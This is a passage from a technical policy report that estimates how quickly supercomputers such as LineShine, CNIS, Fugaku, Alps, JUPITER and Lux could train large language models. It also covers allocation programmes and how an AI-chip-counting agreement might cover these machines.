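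The Tsinghua researchers' move to GPUs may be the best indication of where Chinese developers would rather train. Zhai and colleagues don't name the GPUs in the parts of BaGuaLu-2 that describe its speed, but 2 exaFLOPS at 35% of peak implies a peak of about 465 TFLOPS for each of the 12,288 chips. That is about half the peak of an H100 and very close to the 470 TFLOPS of the accelerators in CNIS, so the test may have run on Chinese hardware. Sunway's designers have also produced a separate AI accelerator card, and Chinese researchers have written communication software for training large language models on it.

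Outsiders would find Sunway hard to program even with AI tools. *CodegenBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write fast low-level code, includes 20 kernels for the older SW26010 chip and calls them exceptionally challenging because so little public documentation exists. This would be much less of an obstacle for the Chinese government, since the machine's builders have the documentation and could give it to an AI system.

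### Fugaku

Fugaku, which the research institute RIKEN operates in Kobe, has almost the opposite balance to Sunway, with very fast memory relative to the limited arithmetic capacity of its A64FX processors. It scored 2.00 exaFLOPS on HPL-MxP, according to *The Convergence of HPC, AI, and Quantum*, a talk by the director of RIKEN's computing centre (Matsuoka, 2025). That is 93% of its 16-bit peak, compared with 38% for El Capitan, but Fugaku's peak is low.

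A group of Japanese universities and companies, including RIKEN and Fujitsu, released Fugaku-LLM in May 2024. The model has 13 billion parameters, and the group trained it on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 nodes. The group ported Megatron-DeepSpeed to the A64FX and reported making matrix multiplication six times as fast and communication between nodes three times as fast.

Training took about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than the larger RedPajama model took on Summit. The 13,824 nodes are about 9% of Fugaku, and their combined FP16 peak is 187 petaFLOPS, equal to that of about 190 H100s. At 10% of that peak, the run would have taken 18 days.

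Without BF16, anyone training on Fugaku has to use FP16 with loss scaling, as the RedPajama team did on Summit, or fall back to FP32 and halve the machine's peak to about 1.1 exaFLOPS. Guo and colleagues' simulation suggests how much FP32 would cost in practice:

| Machine | FP32 speed (petaFLOPS) | Mixed FP16 speed (petaFLOPS) | Speedup | Speedup at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, 73,728 nodes | 187 | 316 | 1.7 | 2 |
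| Sunway, 98,304 nodes | 439 | 1,186 | 2.7 | 4 |

If training behaved like this simulation, falling back to FP32 would reduce Fugaku's speed by about 40% and Sunway's by more than 60%. Sunway probably has less need to fall back, because its processor reportedly runs BF16 at the same speed as FP16.

The share of its peak speed that Fugaku would reach when training a language model is uncertain. The simulation reached 32%, but it depends much less on communication than language model training does. At 10% to 20% of peak, the whole machine would need nine to eighteen months to perform 10^25 operations. Its owners have so far used it to train much smaller networks for science, for example with QChem-Trainer, which *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (2025) describes as a framework for the same kind of quantum chemistry that ran on Sunway.

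### FugakuNEXT

Japan plans to replace Fugaku with a machine that is mostly GPUs. In August 2025 RIKEN announced that it would develop the new machine, FugakuNEXT, with Fujitsu and Nvidia. Fujitsu is to supply an Arm processor called Monaka-X, and Nvidia is to supply GPUs from its 2029 generation. Under Matsuoka's schedule, FugakuNEXT would arrive in 2029 or 2030, and Fugaku would run until 2030 or 2031.

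The design targets have changed a great deal in a short time. In 2023 RIKEN wanted more than 50 exaFLOPS for AI training. By October 2025 the targets were:

| | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT (minimum target) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 158,976 | 3,400 |
| FP64 peak | 0.54 exaFLOPS | 3 exaFLOPS |
| 16-bit peak | 2.1 exaFLOPS | 150 exaFLOPS |
| FP8 peak | no FP8 | 300 exaFLOPS |

There is also a "sparse" FP8 target of 600 exaFLOPS, which shouldn't go into an estimate for ordinary training, for the same reason as AMD's sparse figures. The power limit is 40 megawatts.

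The 16-bit target is 50 times the FP64 target, whereas Fugaku's 16-bit speed is four times its FP64 speed. Matsuoka expects that some simulations needing 64-bit accuracy will emulate it on the 8-bit units, at about a twentieth of the units' normal speed. A machine that does 200 × 10^18 INT8 operations per second would then deliver 10 effective exaFLOPS.

RIKEN is building smaller machines before FugakuNEXT. The first, in April 2025, was a test cluster of about 200 assorted GPUs. The second was due by March 2026 and has 2,130 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for AI and quantum-computing research. At the B200's published speed, these would have a 16-bit peak of about 4.8 exaFLOPS, more than twice that of all 158,976 Fugaku nodes combined. A third cluster, planned for fiscal year 2027, is to use chips one generation older than FugakuNEXT's so that RIKEN can practice running FugakuNEXT.

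If FugakuNEXT meets its 16-bit target and trains at 25% of peak, it will do 10^25 operations in about three days.

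## Training on LineShine and CNIS

Like Fugaku and Sunway, LineShine has no GPUs. CNIS has GPU-style accelerators and reaches nearly twice LineShine's 16-bit peak with a quarter as many nodes. In 2026 researchers ran the same scientific model on both machines at full scale, and another team ran an image model on LineShine. All these tests exceeded 1 exaFLOPS, but nobody has published a language model trained from scratch on either machine.

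### LineShine's matrix units

Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has two LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm cores. The owners have not revealed who makes the chip. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, tentatively attributes the design to Huawei, and Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, suspects that some of the manufacturing or assembly relied on foreign factories. At 690 watts each, the processors draw about 31 of the machine's 42 megawatts at full load.

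Fugaku's cores have only vector units, whereas every LX2 core also has a matrix unit. A vector instruction multiplies two lists of eight FP64 numbers pairwise, for eight multiplications. A matrix instruction multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and adds the 64 products to an 8 × 8 block of running totals.

Repeating that step multiplies whole matrices. To multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the unit does the following:

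1. It takes the first column of the left matrix, (1, 3), and the first row of the right one, (5, 6). Their products form a block with rows (5, 6) and (15, 18).
2. It takes the second column, (2, 4), and the second row, (7, 8). Their products form a block with rows (14, 16) and (28, 32).
3. It adds the two blocks, which gives the answer, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Training a transformer consists mostly of such multiplications, so these units let a CPU train at a useful speed. An LX2 peaks at 241 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, 18 times as much as Fugaku's A64FX. According to the course notes *CPUs accelerator features*, another advantage is that the program never has to hand control to a separate chip. This helps most with small matrices, where the handover can take longer than the arithmetic, and helps large language models less.

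### Small fast memory

Each LX2 has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the cores and 256 GB of DDR5 memory outside it. HBM delivers about 4 TB per second, so a program must do about 60 operations per byte to reach the chip's peak 16-bit speed. That is easier than on Sunway, which needs 180, or on an H100, which needs 300. DDR5 delivers a measured 125 GB per second to each of the chip's two dies, so a program working from DDR5 alone would need about 960 operations per byte.

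The fast memory is also too small to hold a model of any size. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 6.3 billion parameters takes about 100 GB, and a whole node has 64 GB of HBM. The entire machine has about 1.5 million GB, less than a third of Frontier's accelerator memory. Most of the model therefore stays in DDR5, and the program copies each piece into HBM shortly before using it. Zhou and colleagues describe the routine for one layer:

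1. A copy engine on the chip moves the layer's inputs and weights from DDR5 to HBM.
2. The cores multiply the matrices in HBM, while the engine fetches the data for the next layer.
3. The engine writes the result back to DDR5.

Using the copy engine for large transfers raised memory bandwidth by up to 1.4 times compared with having the cores do the copying.

The program must also put data in the HBM closest to the cores that use it. Each LX2 has eight groups of 38 cores, and each group has its own 4 GB of HBM. A group reads its own HBM at 450 GB per second, but reads another group's at only 230 GB per second on the same die, 170 on the other die and 45 on the node's other processor.

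### The Earth-observation model

*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest published 16-bit training on LineShine. The 6.3-billion-parameter model reconstructs satellite images from very heavily compressed versions. It is a dense transformer, so its arithmetic resembles that of a language model. Training on 20,480 nodes, about 90% of the present machine, sustained 1.54 exaFLOPS in BF16, or 15.7% of those nodes' peak. The paper also gives a figure of 2.16 exaFLOPS, but that excludes communication and reading data, so it isn't comparable with the shares of peak quoted for other machines, which include communication.

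Reaching even 15.7% took a lot of tuning. The table shows how many seconds one training step took on a single node as the team added each improvement.

| Improvement added | 3 billion parameters | 6.3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendor's maths library) | 21.56 | 51.31 | out of memory |
| Planned use of HBM | 12.74 | 26.32 | 37.15 |
| Custom vector and matrix kernels | 3.57 | 7.68 | 10.53 |
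| Faster communication | 3.03 | 6.12 | 8.46 |
| PyTorch's own work overlapped with arithmetic | 2.54 | 4.98 | 7.35 |

To decide what to store in HBM, the team timed each operation with its data in DDR5 and in HBM. The backward pass of attention took 38.0 milliseconds from DDR5 and 19.5 from HBM, while the forward pass of an ordinary layer fell only from 6.2 to 5.4. They therefore put all the temporary results from the backward pass in HBM, but only the attention outputs from the forward pass.

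The last row covers a problem that GPU machines mostly avoid, because their CPUs prepare the next operations while the GPUs are still calculating. On LineShine the same processor does both, and PyTorch's preparation took about 24% of the running time. Moving this work to a dedicated thread cut that to 1.9%.

Altogether, the 6.3-billion-parameter model ran 10.3 times as fast as at the start, while custom code on Aurora gave a speedup of at most 1.71 times. The earlier estimate that an untuned port loses a quarter to two-fifths of its speed therefore does not apply to LineShine, where a team that used only the vendor's library might reach just 1% or 2% of peak. A state that owned the machine could presumably reuse the existing kernels.

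The full-scale test lasted only 20 steps, and the reported speed is an average over the last ten. It also used 252 million tokens per step, about 16 times the largest batch that Dash and colleagues found in the training of any open language model. With a batch of 16 million tokens, each node would get about 780, less than half of one 2,048-token sequence. Training a language model on the whole machine with a batch that size would require splitting each sequence or layer across nodes, which adds communication. LineShine is better equipped for this than most machines, because each node has 200 GB per second of network bandwidth, twice as much as a Frontier node, to support less than a third of the computing speed.

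Zhang and colleagues argue that very large batches also improve learning. Starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached a certain loss in 50 steps, while a four-node run had not reached it after more than 5,000. But each full-machine step processes 5,120 times as much data, so its 50 steps used about 50 times as much data as the small run's 5,000. The comparison shows that the full machine reaches that loss sooner, but not that it learns as much from each operation, which is what an estimate of training capacity depends on.

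The press often reported the 1.54 exaFLOPS as the speed of the machine itself, as in TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* and Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer*. A reader who took this for the peak and applied a 15.7% share would get 0.24 exaFLOPS, more than six times too low. Both headlines also put the number of processor cores at 2.4 million. The 40,960 chips in the test have 304 cores each, or 12.45 million in total, so the headline figure is probably missing its leading 1.

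### CNIS and MatRIS-MoE

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests on both LineShine and CNIS. The table compares the two machines node by node.

| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 22,680 | 5,632 |
| Chips that do most of the arithmetic | 2 CPUs | 8 accelerators |
| 16-bit peak per node (TFLOPS) | 482 | 3,760 |
| FP32 peak per node (TFLOPS) | 241 | 524 |
| HBM per node (GB) | 64 | 512 |
| HBM bandwidth per node (TB/s) | 8 | 14.4 |
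| Network bandwidth per node (GB/s) | 200 | 200 |

CNIS resembles Frontier more than it resembles LineShine. Its accelerators run software compatible with AMD's ROCm, including a version of the RCCL communication library, so engineers could probably reuse much of the code written for Frontier and LUMI. Its network is slightly weaker than Frontier's relative to its arithmetic speed.

The model, MatRIS-MoE, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Materials scientists use such models in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy changes as the atom moves, so the program must differentiate the model once to get the forces and again to learn from errors in them. Each training step therefore takes four passes through the model, compared with two for a language model. Zhou and colleagues also used FP32 for everything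 except compressing some messages, because lower precision would make the predicted forces too inaccurate for stable simulations.

The model is a mixture of experts, and the choice of experts depends on each atom's chemical element. This lets the program work out the whole routing plan before a step begins and spread the work evenly. In a typical language model, the routing at each layer depends on results from the layer before, so the program can't plan this way, and uneven loads like those in BaGuaLu-2 are harder to avoid.

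The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters and uses 2.89 billion of them for each atom. The table gives speeds in exaFLOPS with the share of FP32 peak in brackets. "Whole run" includes the time to start the program and load data.

| Version and machine | During training steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 billion, LineShine | 1.20 (24.4%) | 1.03 (21.0%) |
| 11.5 billion, CNIS | 1.05 (35.5%) | 0.76 (25.8%) |
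| 2.47 billion, LineShine | 0.86 (17.5%) | not given |
| 2.47 billion, CNIS | 0.75 (25.4%) | not given |

Start-up took about 24 minutes on LineShine and 18 on CNIS. This matters a lot here because the runs had only 1,000 steps, but it would hardly matter in a run of several weeks. A job would have to start up again after every failure, though, and these times are close to the half hour assumed for restarts on Frontier.

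These percentages are a poor guide to language-model training on CNIS. Its accelerators are seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so 1.05 exaFLOPS is only 5% of the machine's FP16 peak. LineShine is only twice as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so CNIS should be well ahead in 16-bit training, even though the two machines look evenly matched in this test.

The speeds in the table also come from tests in which the batch grew with the share of the machine in use. When Zhou and colleagues kept the batch fixed and went from an eighth of each machine to all of it, the 11.5-billion-parameter version ran only about four times as fast, reaching 0.67 exaFLOPS on LineShine and 0.60 on CNIS. A language model would face a similar limit on these machines, since its batch can't grow indefinitely either.

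Tuning made the largest version 5.0 times as fast on LineShine and 2.9 times as fast on CNIS. The team used the larger versions only to measure speed and fully trained only the smallest, which has 1.09 billion parameters and uses 0.19 billion of them per atom. It did about as well as the best existing models across a wide range of tests and better on some.

### What this implies for language models

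Dongarra's list of LineShine's main applications as of June 2026 includes a 1-kilometre climate model, a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds, earthquake and aircraft simulations, and the two models described above, but no language model. This is only weak evidence that the machine has not been used to train one, because much of the list consists of entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, and a government that wanted to keep a language model secret would not enter it for a prize.

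For training a language model on LineShine, 10% to 15% of peak seems a reasonable guess, including time lost to failures. The Earth-observation model's 15.7% is close to the ceiling with current software, because a language model would need smaller batches and a long run would lose time to node failures. The machine has run at nearly full scale for hours at a time, including an HPL run that took 16,181 seconds, or four and a half hours, according to Lockwood. At 10% to 15% of peak, the whole machine would perform 10^25 operations in 70 to 105 days.

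CNIS is harder to judge because no published 16-bit training speed is identified as coming from it. The BaGuaLu-2 test reached 35% of peak and may have run on the same accelerators. If so, it used about a quarter as many as CNIS has. Allowing for a larger job and lost time, 15% to 30% of peak on CNIS would be consistent with both this result and those from AMD machines. At that rate, CNIS would need only 18 to 36 days for 10^25 operations.

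### Whether CPUs can replace GPUs

LineShine revived an old argument about whether supercomputers need GPUs when it reached the top of the TOP500. Within days, Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler and Satoshi Matsuoka considered in *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026) whether CPUs with matrix units could serve both AI and scientific computing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes an extended version, led by Matsuoka, with evidence from Fugaku and the LX2.

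In his report on LineShine, Dongarra bases the case for CPUs on "AI for science", work that constantly alternates between simulation and neural networks. If one chip does both, the program doesn't have to send data to a separate accelerator. He also reports that LineShine's software can recast many kinds of calculation as matrix multiplications, including some that don't look like them, and keep the matrix units more than 40% busy.

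Matsuoka had earlier been doubtful about matrix engines. He co-wrote *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing: A Paragon of Performance or Grasping at Straws?* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020). He explained to The Next Platform that few programs that directly simulate physics use dense matrix multiplication. He thought that neural networks standing in for the physics might change this, and that "there are tendencies for applications to adjust to the hardware".

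Results from LineShine so far give some support to both views. In *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.34 trillion atoms in a magnetic material, using a small neural network to calculate the forces. The network's main operation multiplies a matrix by a vector, which leaves most of a matrix unit idle, so they regrouped the work into batches of eight neighbouring atoms. The program still sustained only 48.5 petaFLOPS, 2% of the FP64 peak of the nodes it used. The Earth-observation model reached nearly eight times that share in BF16. Matrix units seem to help AI training much more than simulation, even when programmers rewrite the simulation to suit them.

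Energy use is the main objection to using such CPUs for large-scale training. An LX2 draws 690 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100's peak 16-bit performance is about four times as high. Lockwood expects the LX2's design to handle small matrices better than a GPU, but to use more energy per operation on the huge matrices in transformers. The LX2's manufacturing process is unknown and may account for part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much comes from putting matrix units in a CPU.

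LineShine's other weakness is its small HBM, which forces the constant copying described above. This is a less fundamental objection than energy, because a later chip could have more HBM. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026), published four months before LineShine's debut, named energy and data movement, rather than peak speed, as the main constraints on computing. By that standard, LineShine is a weak case for training large models on CPUs. Intel and AMD do not seem to be aiming for that use. According to SemiWiki, their new shared specification for matrix operations on CPUs is meant for smaller models and for tasks that need quick responses.

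The energy objection is weaker for a government that already owns the machine. At the speed of the Earth-observation model's training run, LineShine would need about 75 days and 76 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^25 operations. The electricity would cost about $6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

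## Public supercomputers built on AI chips

Some governments have bought machines whose design is nearly the opposite of LineShine's. Alps in Switzerland, JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain serve public research, but nearly all their speed comes from Nvidia's GH200, a chip that cloud companies also rent out for AI. Training programs written for Nvidia hardware run on them almost unchanged. In 2025 a Swiss group used Alps to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter language model whose training took more than thirty times as many operations as Poro's did on LUMI.

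### The GH200 machines

A GH200 joins a Hopper GPU to a 72-core Arm processor, and counts as about one H100-equivalent. The two exchange data at 900 GB per second, 14 times the speed of the CPU-to-GPU link in Nvidia's older DGX A100 server (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, *SuperOffload*, 2025), so a program can keep part of its data in the CPU's memory with little slowdown. Training at 16 bytes per parameter, the GPU's own 96 GB can hold a model of only 6 billion parameters. Lian and colleagues moved the master weights and running averages to the CPU's memory, and trained a model with 25 billion parameters on one GH200. Users can apply their method by changing a few lines of a PyTorch program. Large runs need it less because they already spread the model over many GPUs.

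| Machine | GH200 chips | Network | Power (MW) | 16-bit peak (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | 23,536 | InfiniBand | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Alps, Lugano | 10,752 | Slingshot-11 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | Slingshot-11 | under 5 | 5.4 |

The chip count for Alps comes from its engineers' paper, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), and is slightly higher than the 10,400 implied by its TOP500 entry. JUPITER has 5,884 nodes with four chips each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026). Lian and colleagues wrote that Isambard-AI would have over 5,000 GH200 "nodes", by which they must have meant chips. The power figures are not strictly comparable, because JUPITER's is its draw during HPL, while Alps's is the number of chips multiplied by the 660-watt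 limit its operators set for each.

Each chip in all three machines has 25 GB per second of network bandwidth. Relative to BF16 speed, that is less than 40% of Frontier's bandwidth, so the machines' usefulness for AI doesn't come from a better network.

### Apertus

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which operates Alps, worked on Apertus with the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. They released it in September 2025 with its training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two dense models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

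They estimated that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, by counting those in each major step of the calculation. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 6.3 × 10^24. Both figures are a bit under a fifth of the operations used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips at a time. To measure how well it scaled, the team held the batch at 16.8 million tokens and went from 32 chips to 4,096. With 128 times as many chips, training was about 102 times as fast, an efficiency of 80%. Each chip then processed 723 tokens per second. At 4.5 × 10^11 operations per token, the published figures imply these speeds:

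| Basis | TFLOPS per chip | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speed test on 32 chips | 406 | 41% |
| Speed test on 4,096 chips | 325 | 33% |
| Main run, about 6 million chip-hours | 312 | 32% |
| Full run with overheads, 90 days on 4,096 chips | 212 | 21% |

The chip-hours exclude time spent on loading weights, failures and early performance problems. The last row is the estimate Hernández-Cano and colleagues considered realistic for repeating the run on a working setup. At the tested speed, 4,096 chips would need only 59 days, so the estimate allows for losing about a third of the time.

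For a covert program, 21% is the safer figure to assume. It is no better than the completed runs on Frontier, where Huginn averaged about 24%, which is a little surprising because Nvidia clusters do much better in short tests. But a GH200 has five times the BF16 peak of a Frontier die, so at these rates each GH200 still did more than four times as much work as a Frontier die.

Training the model used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming each chip drew 560 watts for 90 days. At the same energy per operation, a training run of 10^25 operations would use about 7.4 gigawatt-hours. LineShine's processors alone would use about 56 gigawatt-hours for a run of that size at their best 16-bit training speed.

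The group also tried FP8 late in the smaller model's training. Speed rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip, but the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens it had risen much further, so they went back to 16-bit training. They later made FP8 training more stable by changing where the model normalises its values, but not in time for Apertus. Hopper's FP8 units are therefore less useful than their doubled peak speed suggests. The FP8 run reached only about 21% of the chips' FP8 peak, compared with about 34% of the BF16 peak for the same model.

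### What the Swiss team had to fix

Apertus needed little of the kernel writing that took so much effort on Aurora, Sunway and LineShine. The team started from Nvidia's Megatron-LM and ready-made software containers. The one notable exception came from the team's choice to use a new activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer). Its Python version failed to compile in some containers, so CSCS engineers wrote a CUDA kernel for it, then made the kernel about 20% faster.

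Most of the trouble came from the machine around the chips.

| Symptom | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven speed, slow restarts | Mismatched versions of the software linking Nvidia's communication library to the network | Matching versions |
| Unpredictable slowdowns | A GPU driver feature that moves memory pages flooded some CPU cores with interrupts | Switching the feature off |
| Node crashes | A timing bug in the Linux kernel, which calls from the GPU driver could trigger | A patch to the running kernel |
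| Too little free GPU memory | Linux put system data and cached files in the GPU's memory | Tying system processes to CPU memory, clearing the cache, and checking each node before a job |
| Fluctuating training speed | Many chips read the training data from hard disks at once | Moving the data to flash storage |
| Software crashes | Nodes shared one cache of compiled kernels on the file system | A separate cache in each node's memory |

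The unusual memory problem comes from the GH200's design, which lets Linux treat CPU and GPU memory as one pool. The other problems could happen on any large cluster, and a commercial AI cluster would probably have run into them earlier. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) reports that ordinary supercomputer services had already proved inadequate for the AI researchers who began using Alps in 2023. Its proposals include quick health checks on nodes before a job and better ways to monitor long runs.

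The team planned for a failure every few hours and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, about 24 minutes at full speed. On 1,024 nodes, a failure every four hours means that each node fails about twice a year. The estimates for Frontier above assumed one failure per node every 6.4 years, which may be far too optimistic for a machine whose operators are still learning to run such jobs. After the fixes, large jobs could run without interruption for their whole time slot, which lasted up to 48 hours. Each job queued its successor, so training could continue without anyone restarting it. The operators also kept spare nodes ready.

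Turning the project's text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it strained the shared storage and made it less available to other users for a time. When people working on the dataset fetched large numbers of web pages to check which sites had opted out of AI training, outside internet providers mistook the traffic for a denial-of-service attack and raised alerts. Coles and colleagues worried that the providers would block the centre's addresses and cut off unrelated science.

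Alps is unusually easy to reconfigure. Its operators divide it into separate platforms for weather forecasting, simulation and AI, and can move nodes between them by changing labels in a configuration file and reloading the nodes. The AI platform had about 1,500 of the 2,688 GH200 nodes during the Apertus runs, and the operators temporarily added more to meet release deadlines.

### JUPITER and Isambard-AI

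JUPITER has more than twice as many GH200s as Alps. In November 2025 it became the first machine in Europe to reach one exaFLOPS on HPL. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* calls it the most energy-efficient machine of its class. The site is also adding 744 nodes, but they have no GPUs and hardly matter for training. AI is part of JUPITER's official purpose, through a service called the JUPITER AI Factory. Forschungszentrum Jülich has joined with an Nvidia programme to offer its services to startups.

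Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is closer to a pure AI machine. The British government paid for it mainly to give researchers AI computing. Its widely quoted speed of 21 exaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) is another sparse figure, and its ordinary FP8 peak is about 10.8 exaFLOPS. In 2025 the British project UK-LLM used hundreds of its chips to translate training data into Welsh and adapt one of Nvidia's language models to Welsh. Adapting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

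Apertus is the best available guide to what such a machine could do if a government used all of it to train one large model. At the 212 TFLOPS per chip that Apertus would average with overheads, Isambard-AI would need about 100 days for 10^25 operations, Alps 51 and JUPITER 23. The JUPITER estimate is the least certain because a batch of 16.8 million tokens holds 4,096 sequences of the length Apertus used, so nearly six chips would have to share each sequence. Efficiency on Alps had already dropped to 80% with one chip per sequence. Even at half the speed per chip, JUPITER would finish in about a month and a half.

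South Korea has also chosen the GH200. In 2025, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) ordered a machine with 8,496 of them, which would have a 16-bit peak of about 8.4 exaFLOPS.

### Lux and the other American machines

Lux, at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that also runs Frontier, lists more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in over 500 nodes, with 288 GB of memory per GPU. The FP64 peak of 317 petaFLOPS, at 78 TFLOPS per GPU, implies about 4,060 GPUs.

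Lux ranked fourteenth on the November list with an HPL score of 0.22 exaFLOPS, a tenth of LineShine's. The two are close in low precision. Lux has an FP8 peak of 20 exaFLOPS, so its BF16 peak is about 10 if the MI355X runs FP8 twice as fast as BF16, as AMD's previous generation does. LineShine's 16-bit peak is 10.9. Lux would probably train a language model faster, since AMD machines have reached a higher share of their peak speed than LineShine did in its best 16-bit run. Lux also has better software, because training libraries now support the MI355X directly.

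Half of the 3.5 million node-hours that Lux offers each year go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half go to AMD and paying customers, public or private. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. At 25% of peak performance, that would supply about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly half as many as it took to train Apertus. A customer can use the hours on any share of the machine, up to nearly all of it.

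The Department of Energy and its laboratories have announced several more systems:

| System | Laboratory | Chips | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | due in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | details published in July 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | announced in October 2025 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | announced in October 2025 |
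| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | announced in May 2025 |

ORNL announced Discovery together with Lux. AMD says that Discovery will have full native FP64, so not every new laboratory machine gives up simulation speed for AI. Mission and Vision belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons. Their builder is Hewlett Packard Enterprise (NNSA, 2026).

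Solstice would be far faster than anything else on the list. At the B200's published speed, its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have a 16-bit peak of 225 exaFLOPS, five times El Capitan's. At 25% of that peak, the machine would do 10^25 operations in about two days.

### Counting them in an agreement

An agreement that counts AI chips would cover all of these machines without a special rule for supercomputers. Nvidia and AMD sell the same chips, or closely related ones, to companies, so customs records and location tracking would work as well for a public laboratory as for a commercial data centre. The owners have also published most of the chip counts. JUPITER, Alps, Isambard-AI, KISTI's machine and Lux together have about 58,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated exist worldwide.

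Their owners might ask for an exemption on the grounds that the machines exist for science. Granting one would leave a serious gap, because Apertus was a public research project. An exemption for scientific use would have to separate a climate simulation from a language model that a university trains, and both can run on the same chips.

Machines without GPUs are harder to cover. A treaty that listed GPUs would miss LineShine. One that instead counted every chip with a 16-bit peak above 350 TFLOPS would cover all the machines in this section, as well as El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier and CNIS, but not LineShine, whose LX2 processors peak at 241 TFLOPS, or Sunway and Fugaku, whose chips are far slower. Lowering the limit enough to include the LX2 would also bring in Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a 16-bit peak of about 330 TFLOPS.

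## Shared use, allocations and the cost of taking over a machine

The training times given so far assume use of the whole machine, but operators promise nearly all of the machines' time to other users in advance. The share of the machine obtained, which is the fourth factor in the estimate of usable operations, depends on these users and could be anything from about 2% to almost 100%.

### Who gives out the time

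A research group applies for an *allocation*, a fixed amount of computing time for a named project. American centres count this time in node-hours, each being one node used for one hour. Frontier's 9,408 nodes could supply 82 million node-hours a year if they ran continuously. A node running at 25% of peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 training operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations needs about 7.3 million node-hours.

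| Programme | Share of the time | Who decides | Largest grants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (US) | up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora | managers of the two centres | usually 2 million node-hours per machine | 1 to 3 years |
| ALCC (US) | 10 to 30% of the same machines | Department of Energy officials | 2 million node-hours per machine | 1 year, renewable up to 3 |
| Director's Discretionary (US) | up to 10% of the same machines | managers of each centre | usually small | flexible |
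| EuroHPC calls for AI | part of the EU's share of each machine | EuroHPC | about 2 million GPU-hours | up to a year |
| China's national centres | not published | the centres and the governments behind them | nearly a whole machine, for short runs | not published |

INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. Under the programme's rules, INCITE (2024), panels of outside scientists rank the proposals and the centres' staff check that each team's software is ready. The centres' directors and senior managers then make the awards. For 2026, OLCF reports 75 awards from 143 proposals. The proposals requested 141 million node-hours in total, roughly twice what the programme probably had available.

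ASCR, an office of the Department of Energy (DOE), runs the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). Officials from across the department choose the projects after outside review. The DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offers 20 million node-hours on Frontier for the year from July 2026. If that is ALCC's full 30% share, DOE can allocate about 67 million node-hours a year on Frontier, a fifth less than the machine's theoretical maximum. No project may request more than 2 million on either Frontier or Aurora, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. Most projects get far less. The Department of Energy (2025) announced 56 awards totaling 38 million node-hours across several machines, an average of 680,000 each.

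Some grants are already large enough to train a serious language model. INCITE (2026), the list of 2026 awards, gives one particle-physics project 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier. At the shares of peak estimated above, these could together supply 4 to 7 × 10^24 training operations, and training Apertus took 6.7 × 10^24. ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs Aurora, reports that a supernova project received 3 million node-hours at Oak Ridge. A state would need to misuse only one or two such grants to train a model of Apertus's size.

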